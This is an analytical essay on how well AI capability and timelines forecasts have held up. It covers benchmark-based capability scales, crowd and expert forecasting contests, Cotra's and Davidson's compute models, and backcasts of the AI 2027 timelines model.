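A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all values of C, D and α together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The equation doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

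The fit doesn't use dates or compute, yet the capability of frontier models rose roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues extended this line to about 4.4 units in October 2028. They also related capability to METR's time horizons. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon would grow about 7.6-fold annually, doubling roughly every four months, and reach 17 weeks by October 2028 (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

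Ho and colleagues ran one backtest, using data up to the start of September 2024 to forecast the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cut-off was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They deliberately chose this cut-off as the worst case for their method. Because new results can shift the whole scale, information from after the cut-off may have leaked into the test.

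Epoch AI maintains a version of the scale in different units, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which allows a first check against later data. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. This gap of 24.2 points corresponds to 1.05 units on the original scale, so the extrapolated rate of 0.55 units a year is about 12.7 index points a year. At that rate, a projection starting from GPT-5 reaches about 164 in early September 2026. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167. Capability therefore rose by about 0.69 units a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, a quarter faster than extrapolated and just above the interval.

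Ho and colleagues had found a similar pace in their own data. When they allowed the trend to change slope once, the change came in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They had reason not to rely on this result, because their procedure also detected acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. As with METR's horizons, the forecast depended on how much past data the analyst used, and the shorter window has been more accurate so far.

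The joined scale is less useful for predicting scores on a particular benchmark. Claude models score higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability implies, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower, so the next record depends partly on which company sets it. Scores on new benchmarks are even harder to predict. Most models score near zero on them, where the sigmoid is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the benchmarks' difficulty. That would make the forecasts too low.

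### Do the errors share a direction?

The older forecasts were mostly too low. In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind covering four benchmarks, including MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the results for June 2022. Forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH, but the record was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. They had predicted 57.1% on MMLU, but the record was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's interface limited the width of some distributions, but a group that Steinhardt paid separately, without that limit, had considered a MATH score of 50% fairly high even for 2026.

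The size and even the direction of the MATH error depended on the deadline. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If the question had closed one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

Forecasts improved the following year. Steinhardt published his own forecasts, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the record scores as of June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters again put far too little probability on the MMLU result.

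Other groups also made forecasts that were too low. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong track records. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups underestimated the scores models would achieve on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and that superforecasters underestimated progress more.

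The institute's newer expert panel made a similar error in late 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck may therefore explain part of the miss, especially since a record is the best of several systems' attempts.

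These errors are correlated. Reasoning models raised scores on many benchmarks at once, much as Minerva made several groups' forecasts for MATH too low. The starting score also affects the direction of the errors. A record can't fall, so if the best system solves 7% of a benchmark's problems, the result can land far above the forecast but only slightly below it. Near the maximum score, there is more room below the forecast than above it. The AI 2025 survey fits this pattern, since its forecast was clearly too high only on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark with the highest starting score, but five benchmarks are too few to confirm it.

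Some AI forecasts have instead been too high. Steinhardt's forecasters expected too much progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well image classifiers resist changes to pictures that are meant to mislead them. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor collected a convenience sample of public predictions about 2025 and judged that most had overestimated AI. One person predicted a score of 75% on the exam benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. Taylor notes a selection effect, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

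Raising every forecast to correct for past underestimates would therefore be risky. In the AI 2025 survey, this would have improved the forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but worsened the SWE-bench forecast and the FrontierMath forecasts of people who had already accounted for o3.

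## Did compute and algorithms grow as the 2020 and 2023 models assumed?

The best-known compute-based models assumed growth rates that were too low, and most benchmark forecasts from the early 2020s were also too low. Between 2020 and 2025, the effective compute of the largest training runs grew about elevenfold a year. Published comparisons put the growth assumed by Cotra (2020) and Davidson (2023) at 2.5-fold or 3.6-fold a year. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress, the input Cotra had studied least.

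### How a biological anchor becomes a date

Cotra's model, known as Biological Anchors, starts with a probability distribution for the training compute that transformative AI would need if developers had only the algorithms of 2020. She built it from six hypotheses, each of which ties the requirement to a fact about biology. Epoch AI lists their medians and weights:

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
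|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | The brain's processing power, effective horizon up to 10³ subjective seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | As for short, horizon of 10³ to 10⁶ seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | As for short, horizon of 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
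| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

A brain performs about 10²⁷ FLOP by age 32, but Cotra raised the median tenfold, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterpart. For the evolution hypothesis, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed, on average, as much as a nematode worm.

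She then estimated the effective compute of the largest affordable training run in each year. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's estimate. This probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

Davidson derived his compute requirement in the same way, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, but added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research. His model divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. Tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from the rest. Investment jumps at a point he called wake-up, when AI can do about 20% of the tasks in AI research and 6% of those in the whole economy. The feedback has little effect before then, so data from the early 2020s mainly test his forecast of how fast people would add money, chips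 and researchers.

### Assumed and observed growth

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared these assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. He drew on a 2025 update of Davidson's model by John Crox. The table combines their figures with Cotra's own forecasts and gives growth factors per year, so 1.3 means 30% growth:

| Input | Cotra | Davidson's default settings | Observed |
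|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4.0 until 2025, then 1.4 | 1.9 | about 2.6 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | slightly above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | no growth | no growth | rising |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | about 1.25 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | about 7 until 2025, then 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.7 or 12 |

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and $100 billion by 2040. Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that, by Cotra's reasoning, spending had to double about every six months to reach the first figure and then every two years to reach the second. The sevenfold total in the table assumes that prices and algorithms improved before 2025 at the rates Cotra gave for later years.

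Her spending forecast for 2025 was probably too high. Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate of only $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Davidson's settings were too low. If spending grows by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 2.6, it falls short by a factor of nearly five after five years. Alexander calls both models "pretty close" on spending, which is fair only because the models had to cover about 12 orders of magnitude.

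Cotra's 2020 forecast of compute prices had roughly the right rate of change but the wrong starting level. She forecast 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate for the best chips in 2023 was 4.2 × 10¹⁸, about ten times as much. Cotra had raised her forecast to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, for reasons that Hadshar quotes. A newer chip did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the one she had used, and large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had assumed. Developers were also using about half of a chip's theoretical speed, up from a third. Together, these corrections multiply to a factor of between 6 and 14, enough to explain the whole error.

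Neither model allowed for longer training runs. Alexander measures spending by what companies pay for chips and data centres, so a developer who trains on the same chips for twice as long gets twice the compute for the same spending. This source of growth may run out. Some forecasters quoted by Hadshar thought it unwise to attempt experiments lasting more than a few months.

### Where the headline figures come from

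Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year and that it actually got 10.7 times better. Crox puts the expected rate at about 2.5 times a year and the actual rate at about 12.

The two observed figures are close, and both include threefold annual progress in algorithms. Crox multiplies this by about fourfold growth in physical compute, the low end of the 4 to 5 that Epoch AI measured. Alexander multiplies it by 3.6, the product of separate estimates for spending, prices and run length. Estimates built from components can be lower than a direct count. Crox noticed that Epoch AI's growth figures for spending (2.6) and hardware (1.35) multiply to only 3.5, although its figure for total training compute was 4.6.

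The assumed figures differ more. Crox took his 2.5 from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model. In that model, world output grows 3% a year, the share of output going to computing hardware grows 19%, and the share of that hardware used for training grows 55%, which together raise spending 1.9-fold a year. Software research contributes a factor of about 1.25, and slow improvement in hardware brings the total to roughly 2.5. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 give the same total.

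Alexander's figure of 3.6 is harder to trace. He uses it both for observed growth in physical compute and for assumed growth in effective compute, which may be a coincidence or a slip. If algorithms improved by 30% a year, as Cotra assumed, physical compute would have to grow 2.8-fold a year for effective compute to grow 3.6-fold. Neither Cotra nor Davidson used 3.6 as a constant rate. Cotra's forecasts imply growth of 5.3-fold a year until 2025 and 1.9-fold a year afterwards, so 3.6 is plausible as an average over several years. Davidson's rough calculation also had growth slowing, from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold.

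### Why the algorithmic estimate was too low

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures used to test image classifiers. They trained later classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, and recorded the compute this took. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across their six models, the compute required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year.

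Cotra then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three years for most of her hypotheses. She argued that researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark, but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained. The compute needed for such a model could fall only as a by-product of work on other systems, and reducing it might depend on progress in several areas, such as vision, language and motor control. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that some readers would want to adjust in the other direction.

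About 70% of her error, measured on a log scale against the threefold growth in Epoch AI's data, came from the ImageNet result and 30% from her own adjustment. The threefold rate is uncertain, and published estimates vary widely.

Alexander says the ImageNet result was low because matching a 2012 classifier is easy by modern standards, so researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute. He says frontier AI still had plenty of room for improvement, and that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

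However, the way researchers measured progress probably mattered too. In December 2022, Epoch AI published another estimate for image classification, in which the compute required halved every nine months. That is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, much closer to the rate for frontier AI. The low figure may therefore have resulted as much from an outdated accuracy target and a sample of six models as from ImageNet itself.

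Cotra's uncertainty range didn't account for this error because she used single values for the rates at which algorithms and prices improved. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster, though he had two more years of data. Using distributions for these rates would have given early dates more probability. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

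### What the error was worth in years

In 2020, the most advanced AI system, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. The middle of Cotra's distribution was around 10³⁵, so the gap was 12 orders of magnitude. Dividing 12 by each growth rate, in orders of magnitude a year, gives the time needed to close it:

| Annual growth in effective compute | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (assumed, according to Crox) | 30 | 2050 |
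| 3.6 (assumed, according to Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3 (Alexander's figure with algorithmic progress corrected to 3.0) | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7 (observed, according to Alexander) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 (observed, according to Crox) | 11 | 2031 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes about 8.5 of the 10 years between Alexander's two dates, which supports his claim that one better number would have brought Cotra close to current forecasts. The source of the assumed rate also matters, since the table's dates for 2.5-fold and 3.6-fold growth are eight years apart. The 2.5-fold rate reproduces Cotra's median of 2050 partly by luck, because her growth rates changed over time and had ceilings.

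### How tournament forecasters compared

The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament made similar errors, and most of theirs were larger. Three of the tournament's questions, each answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters, correspond to inputs of Cotra's model. Hadshar converted the answers so that they could be compared. The ranges below run between the group's median 5th and 95th percentiles:

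| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2025 (2022 revision) | 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024 (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 (2.6 to 7.5) | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion for 2025 | $35 million for 2024 ($10 million to $70 million) | $50 million in 2022, $400 million by early 2025 |
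| Years for spending to double | 2 to 2.5 | 8.4 (6.7 to 11.2) | 0.7 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 (1.5 to 3.4) | 0.6 |

The three rows of rates compare recent growth with forecasts that extend to 2030, 2050 or 2100, so these forecasts could still prove more accurate than they look now. The comparisons in the other two rows are more certain. GPT-4, the source of the $50 million figure, exceeded the superforecasters' forecast for 2024 in the year they made it, although OpenAI had not yet released the model.

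Part of the difference on prices arises because the question was about retail prices, not the discounted prices that large companies get. Forecasters also used old data. One team reported that five of its eight members had relied on faulty figures, so some predicted future prices higher than those already available. To forecast spending, many multiplied current costs by a modest factor, and one team thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years.

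The superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra only on algorithmic progress. They were asked about ImageNet itself, so they had no reason to assume slower progress than the historical trend, as Cotra had for a transformative model.

With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI. Even their most aggressive inputs give about 2065. Slow growth in spending accounts for more of the delay than any other input. The superforecasters probably didn't accept the rest of the model either. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own forecast at the end of the tournament was 3.75%. That forecast defined transformative AI as growth in world output of more than 15% in a year.

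### Rerunning Davidson's model

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes, and only one of them used Epoch AI's growth rates:

| Inputs changed | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth of compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Share of AI research already automated | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

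For the second change, Crox assumed that late-2024 AI systems could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research (range 1 to 10%). He put those systems at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude. On these assumptions, full automation requires about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude less than Davidson's figure of 10³⁶. Crox concedes that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data.

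A smaller gap and faster growth together save less time than the sum of what each would save alone, because narrowing the gap saves less time when growth is faster. At constant rates, growing by four orders of magnitude takes ten years at 2.5-fold annual growth but less than four years at 12-fold annual growth.

Crox's 2030 date is the mean of three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. He calculated the scenarios in spreadsheets outside Davidson's simulation, with different assumptions about current automation, the size of the gap and future growth. In the central and conservative scenarios, compute and algorithms grow more slowly after 2024.

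### Why corrected inputs do not validate the requirement

A date near 2030 matches many current forecasts, but forecasts are not outcomes, and some of them extrapolate the same trends. A modeller who already knows the prevailing view can adjust uncertain parameters until the result looks reasonable. Crox's rerun also replaces the biological requirement with a much lower one based on his estimate of current automation, so his result can't show that the original was right.

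Correcting only the growth rate does not test the assumed compute requirement. If training compute grows 10.7-fold per year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, it reaches 10³¹ FLOP in about 2028, 10³⁵ in 2032 and 10³⁸ in 2035. At 3.6-fold growth per year, it reaches 10³¹ in 2034 and 10³⁸ in 2047. The choice of requirement therefore affects the date less when growth is faster.

The data add to the evidence against the lifetime hypothesis. At the observed rate, effective compute passed the hypothesis's median of 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2025, and transformative AI has not arrived. Cotra gave this hypothesis only 5% of the weight, so rejecting it barely changes her distribution.

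Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a similar model without biological anchors, also gave earlier dates with newer inputs. It derives its compute requirement from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as training compute grows. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of 2036 with the default inputs, which extrapolate historical trends.

Alexander thinks METR's time horizons narrow the range of requirements. He considers the shortest of Cotra's horizons ruled out because AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours, and he finds horizons of years unlikely because people can split most long projects into shorter tasks. But Cotra's effective horizon measures training data, not task length. Cotra guessed that a model trained to handle customer-service calls could have an effective horizon much shorter than a call, because much of its training would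 go into learning to write sensible English. A system that does hours of work might therefore have had a short effective horizon in training.

### The dispute over the method

Alexander's verdict on Cotra is partly favourable. AI did improve mainly through larger training runs, effective compute was a usable measure of progress, and Cotra openly identified her least researched input. He can't tell whether averaging several strange anchors was a sound method or she was lucky.

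Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected AI sooner, had rejected the whole method. Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, reports that Yudkowsky gave even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky considered brains and evolution irrelevant to how much compute an AI needs, and he expected new paradigms that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent.

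One of Yudkowsky's arguments, written as an imaginary dialogue and quoted in *Bio Anchors*, a copy of the same review, amounts to a hindcast. If algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, then the old methods with 50 times the compute should have been able to match any AI result of 2021. Yudkowsky thought they plainly could not. Every calculation of effective compute assumes that enough extra compute can substitute for better algorithms, and his objection challenges that assumption.

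Alexander replies that no new paradigm has yet overturned the trend. He gives Yudkowsky credit for a different argument, that if deep learning progressed slowly, researchers would look for something better, so AI would arrive before 2050 either way.

A critic who responded to Alexander's review sided with Yudkowsky. The critic argued that rough estimates can work when each step is only slightly wrong, since five independent guesses, each off by a factor of two, typically give a product off by less than a factor of five. But the calculation fails if one of the guesses is unrelated to the quantity it is supposed to estimate. The critic's example was the evolution hypothesis, in which nematodes account for most of the computation. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The critic thought the extreme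 estimates still cast doubt on the reasoning behind the others.

The critic's further conclusion that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra wrong is premature, because neither forecast has resolved. Even if AI as capable as people arrives around 2030, that would fit both Yudkowsky's objection and Cotra's model with corrected growth rates.

### Did reasoning models break the trend?

Alexander and his critic also disagree about reasoning models. Cotra's model counts only the compute used in training, not the extra compute these models use to answer each question. The critic estimated that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, OpenAI made a large advance with an unusually small increase in training compute, on which Cotra's forecast depends.

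Alexander accepts that METR's time horizons began to rise faster around 2024, but he considers the change too small to matter over 12 orders of magnitude. Another commenter defended Cotra by arguing that extra computation per answer soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so developers can't rely on it indefinitely in place of larger training runs.

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as algorithmic progress. If the same training compute now produces a more capable system, analysts can attribute the whole gain to better algorithms. The trend in effective compute then continues at a faster rate, and Crox considered the possibility that algorithmic progress had risen from threefold a year to tenfold or more. But this definition lets analysts classify almost any unexpected advance as algorithmic progress afterwards, so a smooth trend in effective compute would no longer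 be evidence for the model. A stricter measure would fix in advance the score a system must reach and the computation it may use for each answer.

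## What happens when a timelines model is run from an earlier date?

Running the whole model from a different date tests the equations that combine its inputs, which Alexander and Crox's comparison of assumed and recorded inputs doesn't do.

A hindcast is the harder way to run a model from an earlier date. To run one from 2020, the modeller must use the figures people had in 2020 and avoid parameter values that only later events could have suggested. The model's outputs for 2025 can then be compared with what happened and found to be wrong.

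A backcast takes less preparation, since the modeller keeps today's parameter values and runs the equations backward. Those values already reflect the past, so a match with the record is weak evidence for the model. A mismatch is more informative, because an equation that is supposed to hold for the next five years should usually hold for the last five too, unless the modeller can explain what has changed.

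### The AI 2027 curve

The best-documented case is the timelines model published in April 2025 with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used the model to forecast the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The scenario's date didn't come from this model. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that the timelines forecast mainly explained their reasoning. A fault in the model weakens the published argument for 2027 but doesn't show that the date is wrong.

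The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which it sets at 15 minutes in April 2025. It then works out how long the horizon will take to reach the level of a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put that level at 1.5 months and Lifland put it at 10 years. The method gives 45% of the weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

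t = T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = T × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

As n increases, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and t approaches T ÷ 0.1. The median value of T was 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months and the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. Solving for the horizon H after t months, with a starting horizon of H₀, gives

H = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The horizon is about 38 hours after two years and about five working years after three. After 45 months, the expression in brackets is negative and the formula gives complex numbers. The forecast never includes them, because the simulation stops when the horizon reaches the required length.

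The starting horizon doesn't appear in T ÷ 0.1, so it doesn't affect when the curve becomes infinite. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The formula shows why the peak hardly depends on the starting point. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, all of which fit into the first 44 months. Without any allowance for AI speeding up research, the curve reaches Lifland's 10-year horizon after 36.9 months if it starts at 15 minutes and after 44.8 months if it starts at 15 nanoseconds. Starting 60 billion times lower therefore delays it by only eight months. The median moved much further, presumably because the model's other curves have no built-in date at which they become infinite.

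### The backcast

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model, including a backcast. It revealed a problem in the part of the model that lets AI speed up research. That part measures progress in "2024 months", the amount of progress made in one month at the 2024 pace. The speed of algorithmic research is

V = m₀ × (m₁ ÷ m₀)^(p ÷ q)

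Here p is the progress since the start of the simulation and q is the progress needed to reach the superhuman coder. The speed V is m₀ at the start and m₁ at the end, and Lifland's medians were about 1.1 and 8.5. The model then averages V with 1, which represents compute growth, because it assumes that AI doesn't speed up that growth.

Before the start of the simulation, p is negative and V keeps falling towards zero. With Jurkovic's parameters, the model's average speed for 2022 was around 0.6, which would mean that research at the 2024 pace was about two-thirds faster than in 2022 (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). But Jurkovic had estimated in the same forecast that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. He and Lifland had used that estimate to set the starting speed at 1.1, without checking what the equation implied for earlier years.

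With Lifland's values and a q of 60 months, the error appears less than three months before the simulation's start date, when V drops below 1. Titotal calculated that m₁ would have to be only 1.17 for V to equal 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025. At that value, superhuman coders would barely speed up research.

The same error distorts past time horizons. If progress was slow before 2025, there were fewer doublings before the horizon reached 15 minutes, so the model's earlier horizons are too long. Using median parameters, titotal found that the superexponential curve didn't match METR's data at all. The exponential curve was closer, although it also bends upward because the model applies the research speed-up to every curve.

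A rough calculation with Lifland's medians reproduces this pattern. The table shows the 80% horizon that each curve implies for May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. METR's value for GPT-3 is 2 seconds. The last column uses a corrected speed equation from Lifland and Kokotajlo's reply.

| Curve | Original speed equation | Corrected speed equation |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |
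| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |

Correcting the equation reverses the ranking, making the superexponential curve more accurate than the exponential one. The superexponential curve falls from five times the measured value to two times, while the exponential curve falls from half to about a twentieth.

### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that the speed equation was wrong and called it a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the part of the speed above 1:

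V = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1) ÷ (m₀ − 1))^(p ÷ q)

This version never falls below 1, and it also lowers future speeds. Halfway to the superhuman coder, research runs at 1.87 times normal speed instead of 3.06. This change alone delayed the median arrival date by nine months. Together with other corrections and improvements, many prompted by the critics titotal and Peter Johnson, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

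They also said the corrected superexponential curve fitted the past well largely by luck, since they had not run a backcast before publishing. If they had, they would have noticed the bug.

To check the corrected speeds, they collected six people's estimates of how much AI had sped up research at earlier dates, before looking at the equation's results. They judged that the results matched the estimates within the uncertainty of the estimates. The six people were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three junior researchers working with the project, so the comparison shows that the equation now matches the beliefs of the people behind the model. There were no independent measurements to compare it with.

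### What they rejected

They didn't accept that the nanosecond test exposed a flaw. They argued that how hard it is to double the horizon depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which moves the whole curve later. By this logic, each doubling before the 15-minute level took longer than the next, and an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be about 159 years behind one with a 15-minute horizon.

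This answers the test well, but the forecast still depends heavily on the current doubling time, T. The curve becomes infinite after T ÷ 0.1, so a one-month error in T moves that date by ten months. METR's estimates of the doubling time have differed by more than a month, depending on which years the fit includes.

They also defended the superexponential curve, and now think it should have had more than 45% of the weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with finite effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. They add that long tasks mostly require general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that learns to manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one.

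Neither argument determines when the curve should start to bend. Lifland expects strong superexponential growth only once horizons reach weeks or months, and he thinks the 10% rule is too aggressive at short horizons. All the systems in the backcast had 80% horizons of 15 minutes or less, so a good fit doesn't support the bend he expects, and a poor fit wouldn't have been strong evidence against it.

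Lifland and Kokotajlo gave two further reasons why a poor backcast need not discredit a forecast. One concerns the data for the oldest systems. METR estimates horizons from three sets of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The oldest systems' horizons rely on the set of very short tasks, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider different in kind from the others. They find it implausible that GPT-3 had an 80% horizon of 2 seconds, and think it was essentially zero. This is a fair reason to give less weight to the comparison in the table, but it doesn't explain the failure of the speed equation, which came within three months of the present and had nothing to do with METR's data.

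The other reason applies to the exponential curve. They deliberately gave it a shorter doubling time than the long-run trend's seven months, to reflect recent progress, so they expected it to fit earlier years badly. That is reasonable if something changed around 2024, but then only a year or so of data supports the faster rate, and the long record doesn't count as further evidence for the curve.

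titotal ran the model's second method backward as well. This method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, and adds guesses for the time needed to acquire further skills. Its exponential curve was far from METR's data. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the method measures horizons against top experts, who work faster than METR's participants, so a fair comparison would raise the curves about fivefold. They conceded that the exponential curve would still fit poorly. In any case, a backcast can't test the guesses about further skills, because no AI has acquired them yet.

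### The December 2025 model

Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues replaced this model in December 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the new version's date is five years later than the old superexponential curve's. About two of those years come from projecting that AI will speed up research less before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model projected a larger speed-up partly because it left out diminishing returns to software research and partly because it used the faulty speed equation. Accounting for the compute that researchers need for experiments adds about a year. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about another, as do changes to other parameters, mainly those for the time horizon.

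The new model makes more use of past data. It estimates how effective compute grew in the past, then relates METR's time horizons to that growth and extends the relationship to the horizon required for full automation of coding. A separate curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can automate at each level of effective compute. The modellers set this curve to reach 100% at the level of effective compute that corresponds to the required horizon, and to match their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

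They also used a backcast to help set the factor by which each doubling gets easier. The old model's factor was 0.9, and the new median is 0.92. They considered 0.7 too aggressive, partly because it fitted the past badly. With the old model's 4.5-month doubling time and no research speed-up, a factor of 0.7 gives GPT-3 a horizon of about 40 seconds, while 0.92 gives about 2.5 seconds. This is a sensible use of the data, but because the backcast helped fit the model, the model's agreement with past horizons is no longer a test of it.

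The post announcing the model compares it with its predecessor but doesn't report a run from an earlier date with later data withheld. After the release, titotal said they had taken a quick look and found no attempt to validate the new model against actual data. Lifland did describe it as much better tested than the old one, but he meant that it was less likely to contain simple bugs or conceptual mistakes.

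A test would be valuable because the forecast depends heavily on the doubling factor. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing this factor alone can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Anyone who later runs the December model as a hindcast will also need the original data, because using METR's revised horizons would leak later information into the test. AI Futures Project (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, partly because the team had switched to the revised horizons and added newly tested systems.

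### Why takeoff models have little past to run on

Kwa wanted to backtest his own model, which has 8 parameters compared with 33 in the December model. He concluded that this probably wasn't feasible, because his model is mainly about the automation of AI research and there was very little of that before 2025.

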